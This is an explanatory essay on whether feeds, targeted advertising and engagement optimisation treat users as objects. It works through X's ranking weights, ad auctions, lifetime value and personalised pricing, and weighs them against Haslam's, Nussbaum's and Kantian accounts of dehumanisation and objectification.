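# Treating people as objects in recommender systems, targeted marketing and engagement optimisation

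## What it means to treat a user as an object

Social media feeds, video apps and online advertising systems select what to show each person by predicting what that person will do. Critics say the companies behind these systems treat people as objects, while defenders answer that the companies give people what they choose.

A woman scrolling through Instagram on a bus lingers on a video of a dog, sends it to her sister, passes two adverts without stopping, taps a third, and closes the app at her stop. Meta, which owns Instagram, lists in its privacy policy what it collects from a visit like this, and the website ConductAtlas keeps a tracked copy of the text. The list includes the posts and adverts she views and how she interacts with them, the features she uses and what she does in them, anything she buys, and the time, frequency and duration of her activity. Because Meta records what people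 view as well as what they tap, its data can include the two adverts she ignored. Unless she fills in a survey, though, Meta gets no direct report of what she thought of any of it, including whether she sent the dog video because she loved it or because she found it awful and thought her sister would enjoy that.

*Engagement* is the industry's word for behaviour that a service can measure: clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders items for each person, usually by predicting that person's behaviour. When TikTok first described its system publicly, Tech Brew's *TikTok tells us more about “the algorithm”* (2020) listed the strong signals: whether someone watched a video to the end, shared it or followed its creator. TikTok (2023) describes such interactions as expressions of preference, which the system can use to gauge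 what people like and what they would rather skip. This description assumes that what people do on an app shows what they want, which critics dispute.

*Targeted advertising* extends the method to adverts. It uses data about individuals, or predictions of how they will respond, to choose who sees an advert.

### Why a free service wants attention

Instagram doesn't charge the woman on the bus. Advertisers pay instead, and they need people to see their adverts. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue from advertising, or nearly 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026).

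Advertising revenue is the number of adverts a company shows multiplied by the average price of each. Meta showed 10% more adverts than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which together (1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25) account for nearly all of the 26% growth in its advertising revenue. The number of adverts Meta can show depends on how many people visit, how often they visit and how long they stay. Meta can also show more adverts between posts, but only up to the point where people start to leave. The price an advertiser will pay depends on what the advert is likely to achieve. Someone about to buy running shoes is worth more to a shoe company than someone who is not, so a good prediction about an individual adds value beyond the number of people reached.

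Meta (2026) counted 3.60 billion people a day across its apps in June 2026 and took $59.4 billion from advertising in the quarter ending that month, or only about $16.50 per daily user. In the same release, Meta lists among its business risks its "ability to retain or increase users and engagement levels" and its reliance on advertising revenue.

This way of making money gives the company a constant financial reason to raise engagement, whether or not the extra time benefits the user. It isn't evidence of bad faith, and commercial radio has always worked in much the same way.

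### How audiences came to be counted

Advertisers wanted to measure attention long before feeds existed. The historian D. Graham Burnett, in *Fracking Eyeballs*, traces what seem to be the earliest documented laboratory experiments on printed adverts to the University of Minnesota in the late 1890s. The psychologist Harlow Gale sat people in a chamber, lit up a magazine spread for an instant and asked what they had noticed. Gale and colleagues ran the test more than three thousand times, on a little over a dozen subjects, to imitate a reader leafing through a magazine. Gale wrote of the "attention value" of a part of the page, a typeface or a colour.

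Another psychologist, Walter Dill Scott, took this research to the advertising trade. In a 1903 book, he told advertisers that attention was scarce, since a person who sees words in a flash can take in about four. Psychologists distinguished the attention people choose to give from the attention they give involuntarily, and Scott's advice concerned the involuntary kind.

In the summer of 1925 Howard Nixon, who had recently finished a doctorate in psychology at Columbia University, set up a large painted face in a shop window on 125th Street in Harlem. When a passer-by came close, an observer behind the cloth nose threw a lever, and two magazine adverts dropped into place as the eyes. The observer then recorded, with a set of switches, which advert the person looked at and for how long. The passers-by had no idea that they were taking part in an experiment. (Most of them walked on regardless,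 even after Nixon put a film star's picture in the window.)

Scott had advised against pictures that had nothing to do with the product, such as a frog in an advert for coffee. In the laboratory, Nixon found that irrelevant pictures drew more attention than relevant ones and held it longer. But looking time was only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. Nixon could not tell from it whether people liked the advert or would buy the coffee.

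By the late 1930s Herman Brandt had built a camera that traced a reader's gaze from a beam of light reflected off the cornea. He tested about 200 people to find out how much more attention larger adverts get, which mattered commercially because they cost more. He assigned a financial interest in the patent to the company behind *Look* magazine. These psychologists all studied small groups to learn how people in general look at a page. None of them could rearrange the page for each reader based on what that reader had done the day before, as a feed does.

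In the late 1990s, investors began to put a price on whole audiences. Many web companies had plenty of visitors but little income, so analysts divided a company's value by its number of monthly visitors, known in the trade as "eyeballs". *Beyond Eyeballs, It's Commerce That Matters Now* (Harmon, 1999) included a table of these figures, which valued a Yahoo user at $1,112 and an Amazon user at $2,904. Harmon attributed the difference to people going to Amazon to buy things.

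The greeting-card site BlueMountain.com makes a good worked example. In October 1999 the internet company ExciteAtHome paid $780 million for it. The site had 11 million monthly visitors and, as Business 2.0 (2005) recalled, negligible revenues. The price per visitor was therefore:

$780,000,000 ÷ 11,000,000 ≈ $71

In September 2001 the site was sold again, at $3.23 a visitor, a fall of about 95%. The people who sent electronic birthday cards probably had not changed much in two years, but buyers expected to make less money from them. Harmon's estimate for the site had already dropped from $113 to $68 a user in one week of April 1999 because Amazon had started to offer greeting cards too, while the number of users in the table stayed at 11.1 million.

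The average price per visitor recovered along with online advertising, reaching about $38 by the end of 2005. Business 2.0 used that figure to estimate what some popular sites might sell for, and valued Facebook at $127 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta took in that much from advertising about every four and a half hours.

Taylor Majewski, writing in MIT Technology Review, traces the word "user" to the 1950s, when it meant a trained employee who operated a company's mainframe computer. Don Norman, a cognitive scientist who joined Apple in the early 1990s as its "user experience architect", told Majewski that early technologists saw the user as "simply another component" of a system. Facebook switched to "people" around 2014, although the head of Instagram still sometimes says "users".

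Vocabulary is weak evidence of how anyone thinks, and counting people is not insulting in itself, since hospitals count patients. Critics therefore need to explain when counting people and predicting their behaviour becomes treating them as less than people. Psychologists and philosophers have each offered an explanation.

### Dehumanisation and objectification

In psychology, to dehumanise people is to deny that they are fully human. Nick Haslam argued in *Dehumanization* (2006) that this can happen in two ways because people have two ideas of what being human means. One covers whatever separates humans from animals, such as refinement, self-control, moral sense and higher reasoning. The other covers what people regard as central to human nature, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own, whether or not animals share it. In three studies, Haslam and colleagues asked participants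 to rate personality traits against each idea. The two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, which is decent evidence that the ideas are separate.

Someone who denies others refinement and reason sees them as animals, which Haslam calls *animalistic* dehumanisation. It is typical of racism and genocide, in which propagandists liken their victims to apes or vermin, and it comes with disgust and contempt.

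In *mechanistic* dehumanisation, a person denies others warmth, feeling and individuality, and sees them as machines or objects. The others seem cold, passive and interchangeable, and their behaviour seems caused rather than chosen. This does not require hatred. Haslam associates it with indifference and finds the clearest cases in technology and medicine, for instance when doctors attend to the instruments and the procedure and overlook the patient's experience.

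Only the mechanistic form is at issue with feeds and targeted adverts. Critics complain that technology companies treat people as sources of clicks, whose feelings matter only when they affect a metric. They do not accuse the companies of finding their users disgusting.

The concept is hard to apply to software because Haslam's model concerns how one person perceives another, and a recommender system does not perceive anybody in that sense. Anyone making the charge must either show that the people who design and run the system see users as objects, or base it on how the company treats users, whatever its staff may feel about them. *Development and validation of a multidimensional organizational dehumanization scale* (2026) applies the mechanistic form of dehumanisation to organisations that treat employees as tools or interchangeable instruments. Even there the concept refers to a perception,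 in this case the employees' sense of how their organisation treats them, and the woman on the bus may have no such sense about the company.

Philosophers have concentrated more on treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* discusses a version of Immanuel Kant's rule that one must always treat humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, also as an end and never merely as a means. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "merely" means. Customers use waiters to get dinner and waiters use customers to get tips, usually without wronging each other. Kleingeld, a Kant scholar who offers a new account of the rule, concedes that many think it impossible to say precisely when someone breaks it. The encyclopedia leaves open whether a company that uses information about people's social media activity is using those people. If it is, the rule applies to technology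 companies; otherwise, a critic who appeals to Kant must show that the company uses people in some other way, perhaps through what it does to hold their attention.

*Objectification* is treating a person as a thing. Much of the current vocabulary comes from feminist philosophy, particularly Martha Nussbaum's list of seven features, the first of which is treating a person as a tool. *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys this work. Because the definition is about how people are treated, a company could in principle objectify its users even if all its employees were fond of them.

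### The three views and what divides them

On one view, companies that use feeds and targeted advertising treat people as objects because they model each person as a set of likely responses and act on the model to make money. On this view, that is wrong even if nobody ends up worse off.

Others accept this description of how the systems work but don't think the problem is that users are treated as objects. They think it is manipulation, meaning influence that exploits a weakness or bypasses a person's judgement, or harm, such as lost sleep. They would find a system that neither manipulated nor harmed people little more objectionable than a librarian who remembers what each reader likes to borrow.

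Defenders of the platforms argue that a feed gives people what they choose, since people can leave and yet keep coming back. On this view, overriding their choices for their own good would show them less respect.

This is partly a disagreement about values, which no experiment will resolve, but much of it depends on facts. Internal company documents may show that the people in charge think of users as numbers, or that their views are more mixed. When the woman on the bus lingers on the dog video, she may be showing what she wants on reflection or only acting on impulse. After several years of predicting her behaviour, a system may still be following her tastes or may have begun to change them. The defence depends heavily on engagement being a fair guide to what people want, and on prediction leaving those wants largely unchanged. Better data may narrow the dispute without ending it, because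 the charge of objectification, at least in its strict form, could survive even if both assumptions were true.

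## How feeds and advertising auctions predict what a person will do

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published the code that ranks its feed, in part in 2023 and more fully in 2026. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reviewed the 2023 code in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* and called it a standard engagement-prediction system of the kind most major platforms use. X's feed is therefore a fair guide to how other feeds work.

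### From her history to a few thousand posts

When a person opens the "For You" feed, X's software first looks up the posts she has recently liked, replied to, shared or otherwise engaged with, and the accounts she follows (X, 2026). It also retrieves her IP address, the accounts that follow her back, and the posts it has already shown her.

A model then converts this history into a *user embedding*, the list of numbers by which it represents her. Another model converts each post into a list of the same length. To estimate how well a post suits her, the software multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and adds up the results (mathematicians call this the dot product). Real embeddings are long. A small demonstration model that X released in May 2026 uses 256 numbers, but three are enough to see how it works. Say that hers are (0.9, −0.2, 0.4):

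- A photograph of a heron (0.8, 0.1, 0.3): 0.72 − 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.82
- A football result (−0.1, 0.9, 0.2): −0.09 − 0.18 + 0.08 = −0.19

Only the heron post goes forward, not the football result. The numbers in the embeddings start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them over a vast number of past cases until posts that people engaged with tend to score higher than posts they passed over. Nobody at X decides that the first number stands for wildlife, and it may not stand for anything a person could name. People who behave alike end up with similar embeddings, so strangers' behaviour helps determine what she sees.

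*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the code that X released in August 2026, found that the model combines a lasting representation of each user with that user's recent interactions. If a user spent a week looking at posts about herons, that would change which posts X considers for her, but her earlier activity would still have an effect.

X reports that it has removed every hand-designed feature and that its model now learns what is relevant from behaviour. But Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found that a viewer's request can still include a guess at their gender, with a confidence score, and has a slot for demographic information. Aras could not tell from the public code what X does with either.

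The posts come from two main places. A store called Thunder holds recent posts from the accounts she follows, and a system called Phoenix uses the embeddings to find posts from accounts she doesn't follow. Together they supply a few thousand candidates. The software drops duplicates, old posts, her own posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked, and posts containing words she has muted.

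### The ranking formula

For each remaining post, a larger model predicts how she will respond. In August it made about sixty predictions per post. Most are probabilities, such as how likely she is to like the post, reply, copy the link, follow the author or report the post. A few are amounts, such as how many seconds she will spend looking at it. The model handles each post separately, so its predictions don't depend on which other posts are being considered.

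The software then combines the estimates using the *ranking formula*:

**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)**

The model learns the probabilities from data, and people at X set the weights. *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works* (Partridge, 2026) gives the weights that Twitter published in 2023. The Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), whose title means "copying a link is worth 40 times a like", lists the weights that X released on 13 August 2026.

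| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Send in a private message | not listed | 5 |
| Copy the link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 |
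| Report | −369 | −234 |

(In 2023 a single prediction covered "not interested", muting and blocking.)

Each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will do something, and the number of people who have already done it doesn't enter the formula. Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct them. X puts the average chance of a report at less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so without a large weight the predicted chance of a report would hardly affect the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

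Suppose the woman on the bus is a nurse, and either of two posts could go at the top of her feed. One is a photo of the heron by someone she follows. In the other, a columnist she doesn't follow argues that nurses are overpaid. The weights below are X's from August, and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Heron: chance | Heron: points | Columnist: chance | Columnist: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
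| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.400 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **0.122** | | **0.262** |

X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a person doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the score of the columnist's post to about 0.20. It still ranks above the heron post. She is twenty times as likely to like the heron post, but she is eight times as likely to reply to the columnist's, and a reply has ten times the weight of a like. The formula has only one term for replies, so a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one.

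The ranking is sensitive to the negative predictions. If her predicted chance of pressing "not interested" on the columnist's post were 0.6% instead of 0.3%, the heron would rank above it.

X's real feed has had this problem. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked the users about their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, but people engaged with posts that conflicted with their stated values mainly by replying. The feed also tended to promote such posts. The study was observational, so it can't alone establish that the replies were the cause. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, more or less confirmed this in response, writing that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content".

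Bier said that X had dealt with this by giving the reply prediction "a 15x boost" on posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, which is X's own figure. The boost looks smaller in the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one, which makes the weight four times as large. This larger weight, which X controls, would change the result above without any change in the nurse's habits. If the heron's photographer also follows her, the heron's score rises to 0.272 and beats the columnist's.

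### Weights that keep moving

Twitter published its 2023 weights separately from the code because it changed them so often. It withheld the trained models and user data, which it could not release without exposing people's private behaviour. Narayanan noted that no one could work out from the formula alone how far a given post would spread. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but their audience might have grown by more or less than that, because the feed and its users react to each other.

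He also observed that Twitter didn't seem to predict whether someone would pause on a post while scrolling. He approved, because people slow down for things they would never choose to share. X now gives predicted viewing time a small weight. Each predicted second adds 0.004 to the score, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

The August weights are already out of date. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick used an AI model to help track each release, and found that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 after 24 November, while the weight on a like reached 0.708. X has also started labelling posts that fish for replies. X says predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of these posts, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule is live.

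Critics dispute how much X's releases of its algorithm explain. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called an earlier release "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency. The August release adds the working weights and X's training code, but it uses synthetic data in place of real users' histories, so outsiders still can't rerun an actual person's feed.

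Less is public about TikTok. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, reported in the New York Times in 2021 on an internal document for the company's employees. Gizmodo reproduced the formula in it, which looks much like X's:

**score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)**

The report does not define the terms, but P is most naturally read as a predicted probability, E as an expected amount (here, how long someone will watch) and V as the value TikTok puts on each. The actual values are missing, and the document describes the equation as highly simplified. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, the document gives TikTok's main goal as adding daily active users, primarily by increasing how long people spent in the app and how often they came back. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine.

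### What reaches the screen, and what comes back

After scoring posts, X adjusts their order. If an author has posted several times, X keeps the full score of one post, multiplies the next by 0.625 and the one after by 0.4375, and so on down to a minimum multiplier of 0.25. It can lift a post by a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to see how people respond. It also spreads out similar posts. X picks 50 posts and displays 35, so it has spares when a later safety check removes a few. It inserts adverts last, and may move ordinary posts so that adverts appear only beside material it considers safe for brands.

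As she scrolls, X records what she does and uses the data to train the next version of the model, which helps to choose what she sees next. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, draws this as a loop from behaviour to data, to the algorithm, to exposure and back to behaviour. X therefore learns a lot about how she responds to the posts it selected, but it can only estimate how she would have responded to the thousands she never saw. Whether the loop also changes what she wants is a separate question.

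### How tests decide which features survive

Product teams usually choose a ranking formula's weights, and test changes to other parts of an app, with an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, a difference between large groups is good evidence that the new version caused it.

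Suppose a team wants to know whether a new notification brings people back. It sends the notification to one million users and withholds it from another million. The next day, 40.2% of the people who got it open the app, compared with 40.0% of those who didn't. With groups this size, random variation alone would typically produce a gap of only about 0.07 percentage points, so the 0.2-point effect is probably real. On a service with 100 million users, it would mean 200,000 more people returning each day. With only 10,000 people in each group, random variation would be around 0.7 points, and the team could not tell the effect from chance. This is one reason very large companies can tune their products more finely than small ones.

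What a company measures determines which version of its feed it keeps. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes companies tuning their feeds for how long each session lasts, how much people engage and how many times a day they return. Teams typically also track warning signs, such as how many people turn off notifications or delete the app. They tend to keep a new feature if it raises the main measures without triggering these warnings.

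With autoplay, the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. Some people who would have put the phone down at the end of a video watch another, and average watch time rises. Endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, which was also a place to stop. A team can measure the extra minutes precisely by testing for time spent, but it has to ask users to find out whether they were enjoying themselves or had lost track of the time.

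A company can use a separate model to estimate whether a given notification, sent at a given hour, will bring a person back. A team can then test different limits on how many notifications to send. Too many may lead people to turn them all off, so even a company that cares only about return visits has a reason to send fewer.

Tests detect quick effects much better than slow ones. A two-week experiment will show whether people watched more during those two weeks. If a feature gradually wears people out so that they leave after a year, the team will see this only by withholding the feature from some users for that long. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that subscription services depend on keeping their customers, yet current recommender designs struggle with long-term outcomes.

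### How an advert finds its viewer

Stray and colleagues point out that companies often use separate systems to choose posts and adverts, and that these systems have different objectives. The feed is designed to keep a user reading, while the advertising system is designed to find the advert that is worth most when shown to that user.

Predicting what a person will do starts with tracking them. An advertising company can infer something about what a person might buy from their activity on its app, but the purchase usually happens somewhere else. Many shops therefore install a small piece of the company's code, known as a pixel, on their websites. It reports when someone looks at a product or pays for it. Shops can also send their sales records directly. The company matches these reports to its own users by email address, browser cookie or the advertising identifier on a phone. Aras found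 that when X's feed software requests adverts for someone, it sends the person's country, language, IP address and several device identifiers, including the mobile advertising identifier.

In *similar-audience targeting*, which Meta calls "lookalike" audiences, a shop looks for people who resemble its existing customers. It uploads a list of, say, 5,000 customers, and the platform matches them to accounts. A model learns what distinguishes those accounts from everyone else's and scores the rest of the population for resemblance, and the platform offers the advert to the top 1%. The simplest version would average the customers' user embeddings and find people whose embeddings are close to that average. The shop never sees the names of the people it reaches, and nobody needs to know what the customers have in common, which could be a hobby, an income bracket or a recent divorce.

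An auction then takes place each time there is a space to fill. It is over in a fraction of a second, and the highest bidder often loses. The advertiser states what a result is worth, such as $40 for a sale, and the platform multiplies this bid by its estimate of the chance that this viewer will produce the result. Suppose three advertisers want the next space on the woman's screen:

| Advertiser | Bid | Estimated chance | Bid × chance |
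|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | $40 per sale | 0.05% | $0.020 |
| Mobile game | $3 per installation | 1% | $0.030 |
| Watchmaker | $200 per sale | 0.005% | $0.010 |

The game wins despite having the lowest bid, because she is far more likely to install a free game than to buy a watch. Under one common pricing rule, the winner pays only what it needed to bid to win. Here that is $2 per installation, since $2 × 1% equals the shoe shop's $0.020. The platform can expect to earn about two cents from showing her the advert.

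Suppose the shoe shop's pixel now reports that she spent ten minutes looking at running shoes last night. The platform raises its estimate of a sale from 0.05% to 0.2%, which brings the shoe shop's total to $0.080 and wins it the space. The shop needs to pay $15 per sale to beat the game's $0.030, so the platform's expected income from the space rises from two cents to three. The shop hasn't changed its bid, so the extra cent comes entirely from the platform knowing more about her.

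Platforms adjust the basic calculation. Meta, for example, adds a quality term to the total that reflects things like how often people hide the advert, so an advertiser whose adverts annoy people has to bid more for the same space. Advertisers still have to work out whether an advert caused a sale, because someone who spent ten minutes looking at shoes might have bought them anyway.

### What a customer is worth and what to charge

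The auction prices a single view, but companies also estimate what a person will bring in over a longer period. *Lifetime value* is the total revenue or profit a company expects from one user over the years that user stays. In the simplest version, each user brings in the same amount every quarter and has the same chance of staying for the next one:

**lifetime value = income per quarter ÷ (1 − chance of staying)**

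If a user who brings in Meta's average of about $16.50 a quarter had a 95% chance of staying from one quarter to the next (an invented figure), their lifetime value would be $16.50 ÷ 0.05 = $330. At 96%, it would be $412.50. In this example, one more percentage point of retention raises the value of every user by 25%, which helps explain why product teams pursue small gains in their tests. More careful calculations subtract costs, discount distant future income, and estimate the value of different groups separately. Meta staff once put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old at about $270.

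Advertisers make the same calculation about their own customers. In many mobile games, a small minority of players provides most of the income. If the game company can predict who will spend hundreds of dollars, it can bid $30 to reach that person and 50 cents to reach someone who will never pay. The two may therefore see different adverts even when they are in the same place.

*Personalised pricing* uses predictions about individuals to set the price each of them pays for the same thing. Suppose a shop sells headphones that cost it $50. It estimates that a student has a 60% chance of buying them at $80 but only a 20% chance at $100. The expected profit from the student is 0.6 × $30 = $18 at $80 and 0.2 × $50 = $10 at $100. A business traveller has a 60% chance of buying at $80 and a 50% chance at $100, so the expected profit is $18 at $80 and $25 at $100. The shop therefore expects to make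 the most by charging the student $80 and the traveller $100. It can do this discreetly by setting the price at $100 for everybody and sending the student a $20 voucher.

The student benefits from this arrangement, because they probably wouldn't buy the headphones at a uniform price of $100. The traveller pays $20 more than someone else for the same headphones and may never find out.

It is hard to know how common this is. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, reported that companies selling pricing tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. Their examples were hypothetical. In one, a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results, so the parent pays more even though no price has changed. Different prices also don't prove that a shop is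 using personal data. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and another US non-profit, Groundwork Collaborative, found that the grocery delivery app Instacart was charging different shoppers different amounts for the same item from the same shop. Instacart replied that these were random price tests, and ended them later that month.

### Chatbots and adverts

Feeds and tracking pixels have to infer what people want from what they do, whereas people often tell a chatbot directly. Someone may type that she wants to take up running because her doctor is worried about her blood pressure, that she has bad knees, and that she can spend $90, which is more than a shoe company could easily learn from a year of her clicks.

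Companies have begun to use these conversations in two ways. One is to choose what people see elsewhere. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's exchanges with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and adverts on its apps. It gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, to target adverts. It should therefore not use the woman's blood pressure to target adverts, but it could use her interest in running. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

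In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. The adverts are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows it, to the user's past chats and responses to earlier adverts. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see anyone's conversations, and said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

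Both companies still have to turn the text into predictions before they can use it to choose adverts. What the woman typed about her knees may explain in detail what she needs, but in an auction it would matter only by changing the estimated chance that she will buy.

### What the model holds and what it has no place for

Across the feed and the advertising system, the data about the woman on the bus might include:

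- what she viewed, liked, replied to, shared, muted and bought, and when
- whom she follows and who follows her back
- her devices, their identifiers and her approximate location
- an embedding that sums up her past behaviour in numbers nobody can readily interpret
- guesses about her, such as her gender
- estimates of what she will do next and how much money she will bring in

Other things have no place in these records unless someone sets out to measure them:

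- why she replied to the columnist
- whether she was glad afterwards or wished she had put the phone away
- what she is trying to do with her life, including any plan to spend less of it on X
- what she would have chosen from the posts that never reached her

People leave some trace of their regrets when they press "not interested", though the signal is crude, and of their reasons when they explain themselves to chatbots. Lerman argues that researchers should treat behaviour, preferences and values as three different things, and that to learn about preferences and values they need to ask people directly as well as study behavioural data. When X runs a survey, it puts the survey in the twelfth slot of the feed, among the posts.

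## The view that users are treated as objects

Critics can argue that platforms treat people as objects without showing that the woman on the bus lost sleep or bought shoes she regretted. Assessing their claim requires an account of what treating a person as an object involves. The standard account comes from a paper that mostly discusses sex in novels.

### Nussbaum's seven features

In *Objectification*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1995) compared passages from D. H. Lawrence, James Joyce, *Playboy* and others to work out what people are complaining about when they use the word "objectification". She found at least seven kinds of treatment, which often occur separately. People treat a ballpoint pen in nearly all of these ways. They use it as a tool, assume it has no plans or feelings, and replace it when it runs out. They treat a Monet painting as a thing too, but they don't think another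 painting could replace it, and they are careful not to damage it.

Most of Nussbaum's examples are sexual, but the one she finds most sinister has more to do with money. In Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, a rich collector and his daughter admire their own spouses as if they were antique furniture. Nussbaum thinks they learned this attitude from being rich collectors, so it is reasonable to apply her list to an advertising business. She did not discuss feeds, and the last two columns below apply her list to current systems.

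| Feature | What the objectifier does | Ranked feed | Targeted advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | Uses the person as a tool | Good fit | Good fit |
| Denial of autonomy | Treats the person as unable to decide for themselves | Partial | Partial |
| Inertness | Treats the person as passive | Poor | Poor |
| Fungibility | Treats the person as interchangeable with other people or things | Partial | Good |
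| Violability | Treats the person as something one may break or break into | Poor | Partial |
| Ownership | Treats the person as something to own, buy or sell | Poor | Partial |
| Denial of subjectivity | Disregards the person's experience and feelings | Good, with exceptions | Good, with exceptions |

Instrumentality fits easily. Meta wants the woman's attention because it can sell it, and the shoe shop wants a sale.

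Inertness hardly fits, since someone who did nothing would be useless to a system that learns from taps and earns money from purchases. This is a weaker defence than it sounds. Nussbaum notes that employers in Karl Marx's account of capitalism valued workers for their activity and still treated them as interchangeable with each other and sometimes with machines.

Users are more fungible in an advertising auction than in the feed. Each user has a different embedding, but the auction uses those differences to put everyone on a common scale. The shoe shop can expect one sale from 2,000 people who each have a 0.05% chance of buying, or from 500 people who each have a 0.2% chance. To the shop, someone who has a 0.2% chance because she spent last night looking at running shoes is worth four people who didn't, and anyone else with the same chance would do just as well. The feed treats users as less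 interchangeable because it has to find something that each particular person will stop for. The shop also can't replace its customers with machines, as the employers Marx described sometimes could with their workers, because a bot that clicks on adverts doesn't buy shoes.

Denial of subjectivity is probably the feature of objectification that critics care about most. X's ranking formula, for example, has no term for whether a user was glad she replied. In a passage on slavery, Nussbaum argues that once people decide to use someone as a tool, they easily stop asking what that person wants or is likely to feel. A product team that works from predicted actions can also go a long time without asking these questions, though an app is nothing like slavery.

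Companies do attend to some of their users' feelings. X heavily lowers a post's score if it predicts that the user will report the post, and Meta charges advertisers more if their adverts annoy people. But Nussbaum points out that using something as a tool can require attention to its experiences, if the purpose of using it depends on them. Irritated people leave, so a company that cared only about revenue would measure irritation too. It would be better evidence of regard if a company made a change that it expected to make people happier but cost it money.

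Critics have to stretch the other three features to make them fit. X lets the woman block accounts, mute words and choose whom to follow, which implies that its designers consider her capable of deciding. Predicting what she will do doesn't deny her autonomy either, since her sister could have predicted that she would like the dog video. A narrower complaint holds up better. If she decides on Sunday to spend less time on X, her feed won't reflect that decision until her behaviour changes.

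A tracking pixel does cross a boundary, but by violability Nussbaum means something more like smashing or breaking in. Ownership fits only loosely. ExciteAtHome paid about $71 per visitor for BlueMountain.com, but it bought a website, and the visitors could still send cards through other sites.

Nussbaum doesn't settle how many features it takes to objectify someone, and she thinks most of them can be harmless in the right setting. Instrumentality is the only one that seems to her always morally problematic, and even then the serious wrong is using someone merely, or primarily, as a tool.

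### What "merely" adds

A critic who relies on Kant's rule has to show both that the company uses the woman and that it uses her merely as a means.

Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, someone uses another person if they deliberately do something to or with her in pursuit of a goal, and intend her presence or participation to contribute to it. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to catch a falling child hasn't used the spectator, who was only in the way. But an advert is worthless unless somebody sees it, so Meta uses the woman when it keeps her scrolling to show her an advert, even if collecting information about her would not count as using her.

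It is harder to argue that X treats the woman as an object when it learns from her data. The encyclopedia describes some young hikers, lost on a mountain, who secretly follow a stranger because he knows the way down. They use his knowledge and give him no chance to refuse, yet some philosophers find it implausible that they have wronged him. When X learns from the woman's behaviour what to show people who resemble her, she is in much the same position as the stranger. If companies did nothing else with behavioural data, the charge of objectification would seem weak.

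One could read "merely" literally, so that it covers only people who regard someone as nothing but a tool. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who sees a barista this way and would do anything to her that suited him, but only buys a coffee. His attitude is ugly, but he doesn't seem to have acted wrongly. This reading is little use to critics of technology companies, because it would excuse any firm with a few scruples. Meta, for example, has promised not to target adverts using what people tell its assistant about their health.

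Tests based on consent give critics a stronger argument. The philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that people can consent to being used in a particular way only if they could prevent it by refusing. A repairer who lies about what is wrong with a customer's fridge fails this test, because the customer can't refuse a deception she doesn't know about. A mugger fails it too, because he will take the money whatever the victim says.

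The results for technology companies are mixed:

- **Ranking a feed by predicted behaviour** mostly passes, at least for adults who know roughly what a feed does. They can refuse by closing the app.
- **Testing a notification on a million people** is doubtful. The woman can turn notifications off, but she can't refuse this experiment in particular, because nobody has told her about it.
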